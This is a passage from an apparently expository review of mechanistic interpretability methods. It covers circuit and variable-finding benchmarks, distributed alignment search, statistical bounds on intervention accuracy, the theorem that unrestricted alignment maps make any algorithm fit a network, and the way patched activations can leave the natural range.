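A version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps did best overall. Its CMD ranged from 0.00 to 0.22, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. Patching each connection exactly did not always beat these gradient-based estimates. For IOI in Qwen, exact patching had a CMD of 0.49, compared with 0.03 for the gradient method. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they used fewer prompts for the slower exact method and because effects measured one connection at a time leave out interactions.

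A low CMD is weak evidence about small circuits, because circuits with less than a tenth of the connections account for only about a tenth of the total area. If circuits with up to 2% of the connections recovered nothing and those with 5% or more recovered everything, CMD would be only about 0.035.

### Finding variables in MIB

In the variable track, a method specifies a place in the network, a reversible map of the activations there and a set of coordinates that should hold the variable. For most tasks, the score is IIA. The algorithm for multiple-choice questions finds the position of the right answer, then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the base question labels its options A, B, C and D, and the source question labels them K, L, M and N, with L correct. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer B, while swapping in its letter should make the model answer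 L.

In the addition task, the variable is the carried 1. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. In RAVEL, swapping a city's continent should change the answer to a question about its continent but not to one about its language. Mueller and colleagues balanced these cases, so a swap that never changed the answer would score about 50%.

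They compared DAS with methods that learn which existing coordinates to swap. These coordinates were neurons, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) or the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that represents activations using many features, most of them zero. The simplest baseline swapped the whole vector. The table shows IIA in Llama as a percentage, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

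| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter (multiple choice) | 90 (99) | 85 (98) | 49 (60) | 74 (99) | 74 (100) |
| Position (multiple choice) | 78 (93) | 57 (66) | 65 (76) | 56 (66) | 49 (69) |
| Position (ARC Easy) | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Country (RAVEL) | 54 (61) | 52 (61) | 51 (57) | 51 (55) | 48 (53) |
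| Carry (addition) | 52 (66) | 52 (64) | 47 (61) | 41 (60) | 35 (46) |

The letter is easy to find in the best layer, because once the model has chosen a letter, copying the whole vector copies the answer. The position is a better test, since the swap must produce a letter that may not be the right answer to either question. DAS clearly outperforms the other methods at finding the position on the simple multiple-choice questions.

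DAS's lead is unsurprising because it was the only method that learned its directions from the algorithm's predictions. SAE features generally did no better than plain neurons. This is evidence against using ready-made SAE features to isolate these variables, but the SAEs were trained to reconstruct activations in general, and the benchmark doesn't test their other uses.

No method reliably found a carry variable. Results were at chance in Gemma and only slightly encouraging in Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have this variable, or may represent it in a way that linear methods can't isolate.

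### Comparing the two tracks

MIB supports comparisons between methods within a track, but not between mediation analysis and causal abstraction, so a CMD of 0.01 cannot be compared with an IIA of 66%. CMD measures whether a set of connections preserves the model's preference for the right answer, regardless of what those connections represent, while IIA measures whether a particular variable has the effects that a particular algorithm assigns to it.

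For arithmetic in Llama, the best circuits had a CMD of 0.00, but the best IIA for the carry was 66%. So we can find connections that are enough for the task without knowing which algorithm they carry out. Conversely, a high IIA for a position variable doesn't identify the components that compute the position.

Both tracks received new entries in a 2025 competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining several circuit-finding methods gave some of the best CPR scores and that filtering out connections whose effects changed sign between samples gave good CMD scores, but that no method scored best on both measures.

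In the variable track, one team added non-linear functions to DAS. This raised the average IIA for a city's country on RAVEL in Llama from 58% to 70%, but IIA for the carry stayed at about 53%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible map may learn to compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. The team used its most flexible component only during training, which should reduce this risk, but Arad and colleagues still want further checks. The gain on RAVEL is therefore weaker evidence about Llama than the same gain from a plain rotation would be.

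### Cheaper searches and simpler hypotheses

DAS is slow when nobody knows where to look, because researchers have to train a separate rotation for each candidate place. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, reduce the search by comparing the effects of swaps:

1. Swap each variable of the algorithm on many pairs of inputs, and record how the output changes.
2. Do the same for each candidate place in the network.
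3. Match variables to places with similar effects. The matching uses optimal transport, a technique for pairing two collections at the lowest total cost, where the cost here is the squared distance between the recorded effects.
4. On new pairs, choose how many of the matched places to swap and how strongly.

The procedure can first select a layer and then repeat the matching within it. The selected layer can also serve as the starting point for DAS. Chang and colleagues tested both options on MIB's multiple-choice task in Gemma-2 2B, which has 26 layers. IIA here is the average for the position and letter variables.

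| Method | IIA | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| DAS in every layer | 89.6% | 510 |
| PLOT to choose the layer, then DAS | 87.5% | 25 |
| PLOT alone, with principal components | 86.1% | 68 |
| Learned selection of principal components | 85.7% | 15 |
| Learned selection of SAE features | 75.6% | 15 |
| Learned selection of neurons | 72.5% | 14 |

Using PLOT to guide DAS reduced the time by 95% and accuracy by about two percentage points, roughly the variation between runs. The case for using PLOT alone is weaker, since selecting principal components directly was almost as accurate and more than four times as fast. SAE features did worse than neurons for the position but better for the letter (80% against 66%), so MIB's conclusion that SAE features are no better than neurons may depend on the variable and the setup.

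All of these methods need an algorithm to supply the expected answers. Since IIA compares only final outputs, *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) instead requires only a list of possible answers for each prompt and a rule for how a swap should change the choice among them. For a multiple-choice question, the list contains the four letters in order, and the rule is that the base prompt should take on the source prompt's position.

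The expected answer then comes from the model's own probabilities. If the model puts 70% on the second letter and 5% on each of the other three, rescaling these to sum to 100% gives the second position about 82%. The method learns a subspace such that swapping it transfers this distribution over positions to the base prompt. Because the method needs no correct answers, it can also train on questions the model gets wrong. On MIB, Muratore and Mathis found it about as accurate as supervised alignment with the same amount of data and training.

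This makes the search easier, but a positive result then supports only the claim that a subspace carries the position, not any account of how the model finds it.

### When an algorithm fits only some inputs

Many MIB scores are neither near chance nor near 100%. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* whether an algorithm with an IIA of 70% is mostly right or misleading.

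In one experiment, GPT-2 small learned to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, distributed alignment search (DAS) could isolate each number separately. By layer 11, it could isolate only the complete sum. In the layers between, the partial sum X + Y fitted better than Y + Z or X + Z, but none fitted perfectly. An algorithm whose only variable was the complete sum had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% in every layer. That score is trivial, because swapping everything that determines the answer always produces the answer for the source input.

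Pîslar and colleagues therefore assign different algorithms to different inputs. For example, a combined model could use X + Y as its variable for some inputs and Z for others, and assign the rest to the trivial algorithm. They define the strength of a hypothesis as the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial algorithm. A greedy search assigns as many inputs as it can to non-trivial algorithms while keeping IIA above a chosen threshold.

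In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions. Two algorithms each covered at most half of the inputs with 100% IIA, but together they covered 75%. Another combination covered 88%. These gains partly follow from the method, since the search assigned inputs to each algorithm based on which swaps had worked and scored only swaps between inputs in the same group. The results would be more convincing if a rule stated in advance predicted which algorithm applies to a new input.

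In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) connect two inputs if swaps between them work in both directions, then search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group.

Their first test used GPT-2 small trained to compute "(p and q) or r", where p, q and r are true or false with equal probability. They deliberately started with an algorithm whose only variable was the final answer. At one place in layer 7, the algorithm's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was about 78%. The inputs where it worked were mostly those where "p and q" was false, so the answer was just r.

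This suggests that the place held r rather than the final answer. If it held only r, a swap would fail when the source's r is false and the two inputs differ on "p and q". This happens 0.5 × 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 19% of the time, so the expected IIA is 81%, close to the 78% observed. Li and colleagues then added "p and q" as a variable and repeated the procedure until they recovered the full algorithm. The recovered algorithm matched "(p and q) or r" rather than the equivalent "(p or r) and (q or r)", although the training examples didn't distinguish the two.

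The second test used an instruction-tuned Gemma-2 2B and prompts that list ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs passed the swap test in both directions. The hypothesis worked for the first three statements and the last, but failed for those in the middle. Earlier researchers had found this pattern by checking each position, but this method needed only the swaps. A classifier that used SAE features then selected new inputs on which IIA was 98%.

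The third result is weaker. A subspace trained to hold a city's language in Llama had an IIA of only 14.3%, but about 98% when the source and base cities were both English-speaking or both Spanish-speaking. In those cases the algorithm predicts that the swap won't change the answer, and a subspace with no effect would match this prediction. The 98% scores are therefore not evidence that the subspace holds the language.

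In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly on inputs unlike those used to find its variables. Features with a causal role in the model's behaviour predicted this better than features chosen without causal tests. This is evidence that the variables don't just fit one set of prompts, though predicting whether an answer is right is easier than predicting the effect of every swap.

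### Adding months in base 10

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) studied how Llama-3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Earlier research had found that language models represent months and weekdays in a circle, which might suggest that the model would instead move six steps around a circle of twelve.

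They first used DAS to look for the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer at the last token of the prompt. The IIA for the starting month was close to 100% just before the MLP in layer 18 and about 80 percentage points lower just after it. Soon after this layer, DAS could isolate the answer with an IIA of 100%. The same change occurred in the same layer for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition, which suggested a common mechanism but did not show how it worked.

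To test whether the mechanism was addition, researchers patched activations from one task into another. When they copied the subspace for the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". At layer 18, the patch worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without patching. For weekdays and hours, it worked at least 40% of the time.

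Feucht and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, patching from month questions into addition prompts, which separates the two hypotheses more sharply. A circle of twelve would represent nine months and twenty-one months in the same way, because both correspond to September, but the model output different numbers for them. It gave the predicted sum, or the sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never gave a month. Even for month questions that the model answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, the patched run gave the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases. Many of the model's errors on month questions therefore seem to come from converting the sum to a month, not from the addition.

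The researchers traced much of the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18. Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero lowered it only to 86%. The neurons form groups that respond to the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The cycle of 2, for example, separates odd sums from even ones. When they removed the two neurons in that group, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

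A network that tracks the sum in several cycles need not add column by column, so it may have no separate variable for the carried 1. This may explain why nobody found a carry variable in MIB, which used the same Llama model, but Feucht and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The patching results are strong evidence that Llama computes an ordinary sum in these tasks, because they include outputs that the circular algorithm doesn't predict. The account of the neurons is less complete. The researchers had to make the cyclic features ten times their normal size to change the model's answer by editing them directly. They did not work out how the model turns 14 into February, and they tested only one model and only questions that count forwards.

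### Error bounds on IIA

Most of these studies report IIA as a single number from a finite sample of swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats this number as an estimate of an average over a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions, both of which the researcher must state. The same approach applies to any score between 0 and 1, including the share of a behaviour that activation patching restores.

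If a researcher fixes the number of swaps, n, in advance and draws them independently, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true IIA lies within

b = √( log(2/δ) / 2n )

of the measured one. With 1,000 swaps and δ = 0.05, b is 4.3 percentage points, so a measured IIA of 90% means a true value between about 86% and 94%. Narrowing the margin to one point takes about 18,400 swaps.

MIB's hidden test set for the simple multiple-choice task has only 50 questions, so with one swap per question, b would be 19 points. An exact calculation for right-or-wrong outcomes gives a narrower range, roughly 78% to 97% for 45 successes in 50. Without a paired comparison or more data, a difference of a few points between two methods on such a test is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

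The margin also depends on the swaps being independent. The million swaps in the BERT experiment all came from the same 1,000 examples, so entering n = 1,000,000 would give a margin that is far too small. Choosing the best of many layers also makes the margin too small, and the simplest correction is to divide δ among the layers. For the 32 layers of Llama-3.1 8B, with 1,000 swaps in each, this raises the margin from 4.3 to 6.0 points.

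Researchers often check their results during an experiment and stop when they look good. The formula doesn't allow this, because each check is another chance for an unusually high result. Asiaee solves this by dividing the permitted error among all possible stopping points:

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These values add up to δ over all n. Using δₙ in place of δ gives bounds that hold at every n simultaneously, so the researcher can stop at any time. This widens the margin, from 4.3 to 9.5 points at 1,000 swaps. A more complicated method, which narrows the bounds when the scores vary little, reduced the number of swaps needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments on image classifiers and on IOI circuits in GPT-2 small.

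A researcher may also want to test more of the swaps that are likely to fail. This would bias a plain average, so Asiaee weights each swap by its probability under the stated distribution divided by its probability under the distribution used for sampling. Suppose a difficult kind of swap makes up 10% of the stated distribution but 55% of the sample. Each difficult swap gets a weight of about 0.1/0.55 = 0.18, and each of the others gets 0.9/0.45 = 2. The weighted average then estimates the IIA under the stated distribution. To prevent huge weights, a fixed share of the swaps must come from the stated distribution.

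These bounds cover only sampling error and apply only to the stated inputs and interventions. As Asiaee notes, swapping each variable with 10% probability mostly tests small changes to the network's state, while 50% probability tests much larger ones, so a bound for one doesn't apply to the other.

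## Control experiments on small and untrained networks

Even when IIA is measured precisely, a wrong algorithm might score just as high. Researchers therefore check whether the tests fail when they should by running them on networks for which they already know the correct result: networks small enough to search completely, networks trained to follow a particular algorithm, and untrained networks with random weights.

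### Several explanations for one small network

Consider a network with two inputs, p and q, which are 0 or 1, and three hidden neurons that all do the same job:

H1 = H2 = H3 = ReLU(p + q − 1)

O = H1 + H2 + H3 − 0.5

The output is True if O is positive, which happens only when both inputs are 1. If we keep any one, any two or all three of the hidden neurons and set the rest to zero, the output is still right for all four inputs, so seven circuits reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly.

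We can narrow down the seven circuits by patching the neurons outside each one. We run the network on (0, 1), where the output is False, and give every neuron outside the circuit its value from (1, 1). If the output changes to True, the circuit has left out one or more neurons that could produce that output without it. Only the full set of three neurons passes this test, and the other six circuits fail.

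In the toy experiment, this kind of test could not distinguish between explanations with different connections, probably because it overwrites the activations of whole components. Once we set two neurons by hand, the result is the same whether or not an explanation includes a connection between them. Path patching might distinguish between some of these explanations.

Méloux and colleagues showed that several algorithms can fit one network and that one algorithm can fit several subspaces of it, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) recounts. DAS adds candidates because it can choose new coordinates for the activations, and the number of wrong algorithms that pass depends on how freely it may choose them.

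### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter and colleagues prove that, if the alignment map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The theorem covers swaps of values that the network produces on some input, possibly after earlier swaps. It has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
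2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations. The hand-built equality network violates this assumption, because neurons 1 to 4 are all zero whenever the first two objects match, whatever those objects are.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer, so for each output some activation vector at that layer would produce it.
4. The network's order of computation can match the algorithm's. Each variable needs a coordinate of its own, in a layer after those of the variables it depends on, and every layer must have at least one coordinate to spare.
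5. The network solves the task.

We can show how the proof works with four inputs, numbered 1 to 4, and an algorithm with one variable, V, which we assign to a layer.

1. Each input has its own activation vector. Give the vector for input 1 the new coordinates (1, 1), the vector for input 2 the coordinates (2, 2), and so on. The first coordinate will hold V and the second is spare. Either coordinate is enough to identify the input, so we can read the value of V from the first one.
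2. Take input 2 as the base and input 4 as the source, and swap the first coordinate. The result is (4, 2). No input produces this pair, so we are still free to decide which activation vector it stands for.
3. Work out what the algorithm outputs on input 2 when V takes its value from input 4. Let (4, 2) stand for an unused activation vector that makes the network give this output.
4. Do the same for the other 11 mixed pairs.

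Every swap now gives the output the algorithm predicts, so IIA is 100%. But the map is just a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The network contributes only a distinct vector for each input and, for each output, at least one vector that produces it.

If a vector clearly favours one output, so do all vectors close enough to it. Each output therefore has uncountably many vectors, and the inputs and swaps need only countably many, so unused vectors always remain. For an algorithm with variables in several layers, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer and uses the spare coordinates to carry the earlier values forward.

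The last assumption is necessary because pairs such as (2, 2) must represent the vector that the network actually produces on input 2. If the network gets that input wrong, no choice of map can correct the error.

Sutter and colleagues argue that the other assumptions are reasonable for language models. They prove that a transformer with random weights loses no information, with probability 1, if we treat its weights and activations as exact real numbers. The third assumption can fail in theory because a model with too few dimensions may be unable to rank some tokens first, but in practice it seems that any token can be ranked first.

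The rotation in ordinary DAS lacks this freedom because it applies one rule to all vectors. Once we have chosen the rotation to suit some pairs of inputs, we can't decide separately where the other mixed pairs should go.

### Trained networks and flexible maps

To find out how much of this happens in practice, Sutter and colleagues trained networks on the hierarchical equality task. Each network had three layers of 16 neurons, and each object was a list of four random numbers. The networks answered over 99% of the examples correctly. The researchers then tested three algorithms:

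- work out whether each pair matches, then compare the two results;
- work out whether the first pair matches, then find the answer in one step;
- copy the first object, then find the answer in one step.

The experiments used three types of alignment map. The simplest assigned individual neurons to variables. The second was linear, as in ordinary DAS. The third was a non-linear, reversible neural network, which had ten layers in the main experiment.

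Individual neurons generally gave the lowest IIA. With linear maps, the first two algorithms fitted well in the early layers, but their IIA fell substantially in the third, which could mean that the network has by then combined the two equalities into an answer. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to 100% in all three layers, so those results don't show where the network computes the equalities or stops storing them separately.

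The algorithm that copies the first object scored about 50% with every type of map, no better than guessing. Sutter and colleagues think this happened because the map was too small, rather than because the test correctly rejected the algorithm. They ran the network on 1,280,000 random inputs and found no two with the same activations, so the activations probably still encoded the first object's identity. The non-linear map could memorise 1,000 training examples, with an IIA above 99% on them, but when fitted to 1,280,000 examples it did not get above 55% even on the training data.

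The network had also made the table harder to learn. In the third layer, the closest inputs that agreed on both equalities were about 0.0003 apart, and the closest that disagreed on at least one were about 0.015 apart, compared with 0.085 and 0.16 for the raw inputs. So the network had pushed together inputs that it no longer needed to distinguish. We can learn something about the network from the 50% score, but only if we also consider the size of the map and the amount of data.

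### Networks with a known algorithm

Sutter and colleagues also trained networks to use an algorithm that they had picked in advance. The input is three pairs of objects. Let P, Q and R record whether the first, second and third pair match. The right answer is

(P and Q) or (Q and R)

which always equals

Q and (P or R)

These formulas suggest two algorithms, one that stores "P and Q" and "Q and R" as its variables and one that stores Q and "P or R". They give the same answer on every input but differ under intervention. Suppose that only P is true on the base and only Q is true on the source, so that both answers are False. In the second algorithm, taking Q from the source changes the answer to True, because "P or R" is true on the base. In the first, both variables are false on both inputs, so swapping them changes nothing.

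The researchers used interchange intervention training to make two networks each store the variables of a different algorithm in their second layer. The first network stored "P and Q" and "Q and R", and the second stored Q and "P or R". With linear maps, the algorithm each network was trained on had an IIA of about 100% in that layer, while the other algorithm scored about 75% in the first network and about 65% in the second. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored about equally well in both networks.

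Therefore, only the linear maps could identify the right algorithm. The training made this easier for them, though, by putting each variable directly into its own group of neurons. A network that develops its own way of storing the variables may be harder to read. The experiment also shows that intermediate scores can mislead. Even with a linear map, a wrong algorithm can score clearly above 50%, which is about what a swap that did nothing would score on this task.

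### Untrained networks

A network with random weights should fail any test of whether it has learned an algorithm. Earlier researchers had noticed that alignment methods sometimes score above chance on such networks. In the hierarchical equality task, Sutter and colleagues got an IIA of over 80% from an untrained network in the best of five runs with their most complex map. Guessing would give about 50%. As they trained the network, simpler maps gradually reached similar scores.

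The map probably produced this result by solving part of the task itself. Memorisation can't explain the result, because the test used new random numbers. A random layer preserves nearly all the information in its input, so a flexible map can compute from the activations whether the first pair matches and store that in a block of coordinates. After the swap, running the same map in reverse can produce activations that lead to the required answer.

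The language-model experiments tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the IOI task. The proposed algorithm uses one true-or-false variable to record whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second, then outputs the name that isn't repeated. Only the two names counted as possible answers, so guessing would again give about 50% accuracy. Sutter and colleagues fitted each map on a million swaps in the model's middle layer.

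Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learn to do the task. Yet with non-linear maps, untrained models of every size had near-perfect IIA, and the two smallest models scored lower after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late training squeezes the activations of small models into a few directions, which makes the information harder for the map to reach. If so, the scores don't show that these models follow the algorithm when their weights are random and partly lose it as they learn language. IIA with a flexible map would mostly measure how accessible the information about the input is, and reveal little about what the model does with it.

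They then followed the 410-million-parameter model through its training. The model began to do the task at around step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers had near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. A map with four layers did nearly as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training, and linear maps came close to it only in the fully trained model.

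The theorem does not cover untrained networks, because they don't solve the task. In the four-input example, such a network would give wrong outputs for pairs like (2, 2). But an experiment that swaps between different inputs hardly ever tests those pairs, so errors on them barely lower IIA. An analyst can detect the problem by also measuring the network's accuracy without swaps.

Flexible maps can score well, but they are hard to fit. In one untrained model, the loss stayed flat for thousands of steps before it suddenly dropped. Sutter and colleagues also repeated the IOI test on five versions of the 410-million-parameter model trained from different random starting points. One version never learned the task. Another did, but they could not find a good alignment for it even with a non-linear map, and they suspect they had not trained the map well enough. A failed search with a flexible map,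 like one with a rotation, is therefore only weak evidence that a model does not implement an algorithm.

### New sentences and new names

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs. The map in the proof works like a lookup table, with no entry for any input that was unavailable when it was built. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe the map as an extreme form of overfitting.

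The main IOI experiment used different sentences for training and testing, but the same names could appear in both. A repeat on the 410-million-parameter model used separate names for each. Even a non-linear map no longer produced an alignment for the untrained model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still had perfect IIA and the linear map scored reasonably well.

This control distinguishes the trained model from the untrained one without restricting the map to linear functions. It also suggests that the map for the untrained model had learned particular names rather than repetition in general. The trained model seems to store repetition in a similar way for different names, so a map trained on one set of names can work on another.

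New inputs are not always enough. In the equality task, the test objects were also new, yet the untrained network still exceeded 80%. A flexible map can learn to compare any two lists of random numbers if the test lists come from the same distribution as the training lists. New inputs are a useful control only if they differ from the training inputs in a way that the trained network can handle and the map alone can't. Nobody has a general method for finding such inputs, and names in IOI are an unusually convenient case.

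### The older dispute about probes

Researchers had a similar argument about probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A simple probe may miss information that the network uses, but a powerful one may memorise the answers or compute the variable itself, in which case its accuracy is weak evidence about the network. Some researchers corrected for how much a probe could memorise. Others reported accuracy together with the probe's complexity, or penalised probes that needed a long description. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers never settled the question.

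Passing an intervention test is stronger evidence than decoding a variable only if the alignment map is restricted. A probe only reads activations, whereas a swap has to change the network's output in the predicted way. But the alignment map also turns the swapped coordinates back into activations, and a flexible map can return whatever activations produce the predicted output.

The remedies from the probing debate are still useful here. In the 410-million-parameter model, the best IIA was close to 100% both before and after training, so that number alone is uninformative. However, the map needed to reach it became simpler during training, going from a multi-layer non-linear map to a nearly linear one. Reporting IIA for maps of varying complexity would show this change.

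IIA with linear maps rose along with the model's own performance, so Sutter and colleagues are tempted to believe that the model represents the variable linearly, though they say they can't formally justify this intuition. IIA with these maps also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may perform part of the task's computation itself.

### Limiting the map on principle

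Philosophers met the same difficulty when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that simple answers make the idea trivial because they put so few limits on how we may match an object's states to a computer's. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) add a limit by defining a system as implementing an algorithm if we can re-express the system's variables, using a function from a suitable class, so that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the result. On this view, the theorem shows that the class of all reversible functions is unsuitable, but it is not an objection to causal abstraction itself.

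They use a small circuit to show what can go wrong. The ordinary two-step circuit for hierarchical equality stores whether each pair matches, as B1 and B2. Now take a circuit with two different variables:

D1 = whether the first pair matches

D2 = the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs

The output copies D2, and nothing uses D1. We can still recover B1 and B2 by a reversible change of variables:

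B1 = D1

B2 = (D1 equals D2)

For example, if only the first pair matches, D1 is 1 and D2 is 0. They differ, so B2 is 0, which is correct. If we allow this change of variables, the second circuit implements the two-step algorithm, although it never compares two stored equalities.

The interventions show how strained this description is. Setting B1 to 0 in the ordinary circuit overwrites one variable. To get the same effect in the second circuit, we have to set D1 to 0 and also replace the function for D2 with one that outputs 1 when the second pair differs. Geiger and colleagues ask whether we would want to call this an implementation. It seems better not to, because the replacement function performs the step the circuit is supposed to perform.

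### The case for linear maps

Excluding such cases does not establish that linear maps are the right class. The main argument for linear maps is that later parts of a network can easily read information stored linearly. Neuroscientists often make the same assumption about brains. Researchers have also found linear representations for many tasks, including arithmetic, sentiment and factual recall. However, Geiger and colleagues point out that all this research assumes a linear map can find the variable if it is present.

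Some small networks represent variables non-linearly. One group trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, to repeat sequences. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude. Copies of the same symbol in two positions therefore lie along a single line, and no linear map can separate them. Another group reported that a transformer trained on the board game Othello represented the board non-linearly, but later researchers found a linear representation. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

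Sutter and colleagues are more doubtful. They cite the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week as strong evidence that some concepts have non-linear representations. The disagreement is partly about what "linear" means. The seven days don't lie along one direction, but their circle lies in a plane, and DAS can swap a whole plane. The circle is therefore much weaker evidence against using linear maps to find a concept's subspace than against giving each concept one direction.

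Geiger and colleagues argue that the class of maps should be chosen according to what we want an explanation for, rather than fixed in advance, and they connect this choice to prediction and generalisation. The purpose of the explanation also affects which algorithm we choose. Suppose a network treats one unequal pair of objects as equal and gives a wrong answer. An algorithm with this exception written into it fits the network perfectly. The simpler algorithm fits less well, but it lets us say that the network has made a mistake, and it may predict better in other cases. These advantages can justify a small loss of IIA.

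### Changes within a block of coordinates

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) start with an abstraction that already works, in which each concept has its own block of coordinates, and ask which reversible changes of coordinates are guaranteed to preserve it. They ask this because separately trained networks may store the same concept in corresponding blocks but use different coordinates inside them.

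They prove that a change preserves every abstraction built on the blocks if and only if it consists of two steps. The first transforms the coordinates inside each block in any reversible way, linear or not. The second moves coordinates to new positions and updates the record of which coordinates belong to which concept.

A case with two bits, each a block of its own, shows why mixing blocks causes trouble. Let X1 and X2 be the old coordinates, and let the new ones be

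Y1 = 1 if X1 and X2 differ, and 0 otherwise

Y2 = X2

Setting X1 to 0 in the old coordinates means copying Y2 into Y1 in the new ones. The new value of Y1 depends on the current state, so the intervention no longer sets a variable to a fixed value. Recovering X1 also requires both Y1 and Y2, so the two concepts no longer have separate blocks. The strained description of the equality circuit mixes its variables in the same way.

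A change outside the permitted class can still preserve a particular abstraction. Suppose the first block has two bits and the concept is whether they differ. Flipping both bits whenever a certain bit in the second block is 1 mixes the blocks, but it preserves the concept because flipping both bits never changes whether they differ.

The theorem justifies accepting some non-linear maps, since a non-linear change inside a block is harmless. It does not help us find the blocks or check that the original abstraction was right. If a flexible map has fitted an algorithm to an untrained network, changes within the resulting blocks will preserve that abstraction too. In a small experiment on artificial data, Zaghw and colleagues trained autoencoders separately, each learning to compress and then reconstruct data. They converted interventions on one network's blocks into interventions on another's,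 with roughly the intended effects.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

If many algorithms fit the same network, it may be easier to tell whether two networks work the same way than to identify how they work. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test this without specifying the algorithm either network uses. Sun and Toneva create variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should not change how the model solves the task. They then check whether each model's activations are more similar to those of its own variants or to those of the other model, measuring similarity by how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other.

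Let w be the number of models, out of two, that are closer to their own variant, averaged over many rounds. The score, which they call congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |w − 1|

If the models work differently, each should always be closer to its own variant, so w is 2 and congruity is 0. If nothing distinguishes them, each comparison is like a coin toss, so w is about 1 and congruity is close to 1.

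Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms as transformers, in a programming language of the kind Tracr compiles, and made 100 variants of each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its elements. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy would not have distinguished them. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm and lower between those with different ones. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

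They then applied the test to GPT-2 and Pythia models on IOI. Earlier researchers had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium, and a different one that Pythia models of several sizes share. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with those findings. However, two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

The results for hand-written algorithms are good evidence that the test can fail when it should. The evidence from language models is weaker because models in the same family also share much of their design and training, which might make their activations similar even if they solved the task differently. A better control would compare two models from one family with different circuits, or two models from different families with the same circuit. The test also depends on researchers having identified each model's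 circuit correctly, and its similarity measure assumes that linear maps are the right way to compare activations.

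## Whether interventions create unnatural activations

A swap can mislead even when the algorithm and the alignment map are sensible, because it may put the network into a state that it never enters in a normal run. Mediation analysis and causal abstraction both use patched runs as evidence about normal ones, which assumes that later layers respond to a patched activation as they would to one an input produced.

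### How a mixture leaves the normal range

Swapping part of an activation vector can produce a combination of values that doesn't occur naturally, even if each value does. Similarly, if a table lists the heights and weights of some adults and toddlers, copying an adult's height into a toddler's row could pair 180 cm with 12 kg. Both numbers occur in the table, but nobody in it has that height and weight.

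Grant, Han and colleagues show how general this is in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. They prove that coordinate swaps always stay inside a set of activations only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take. Among convex sets, which have no holes or dents, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes qualify. For DAS, the axes are those of the learned rotation.

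The hand-built equality network meets this condition, but we have no reason to expect the same of a whole language model layer, where many features occur together.

### Zeros, averages and activations from other prompts

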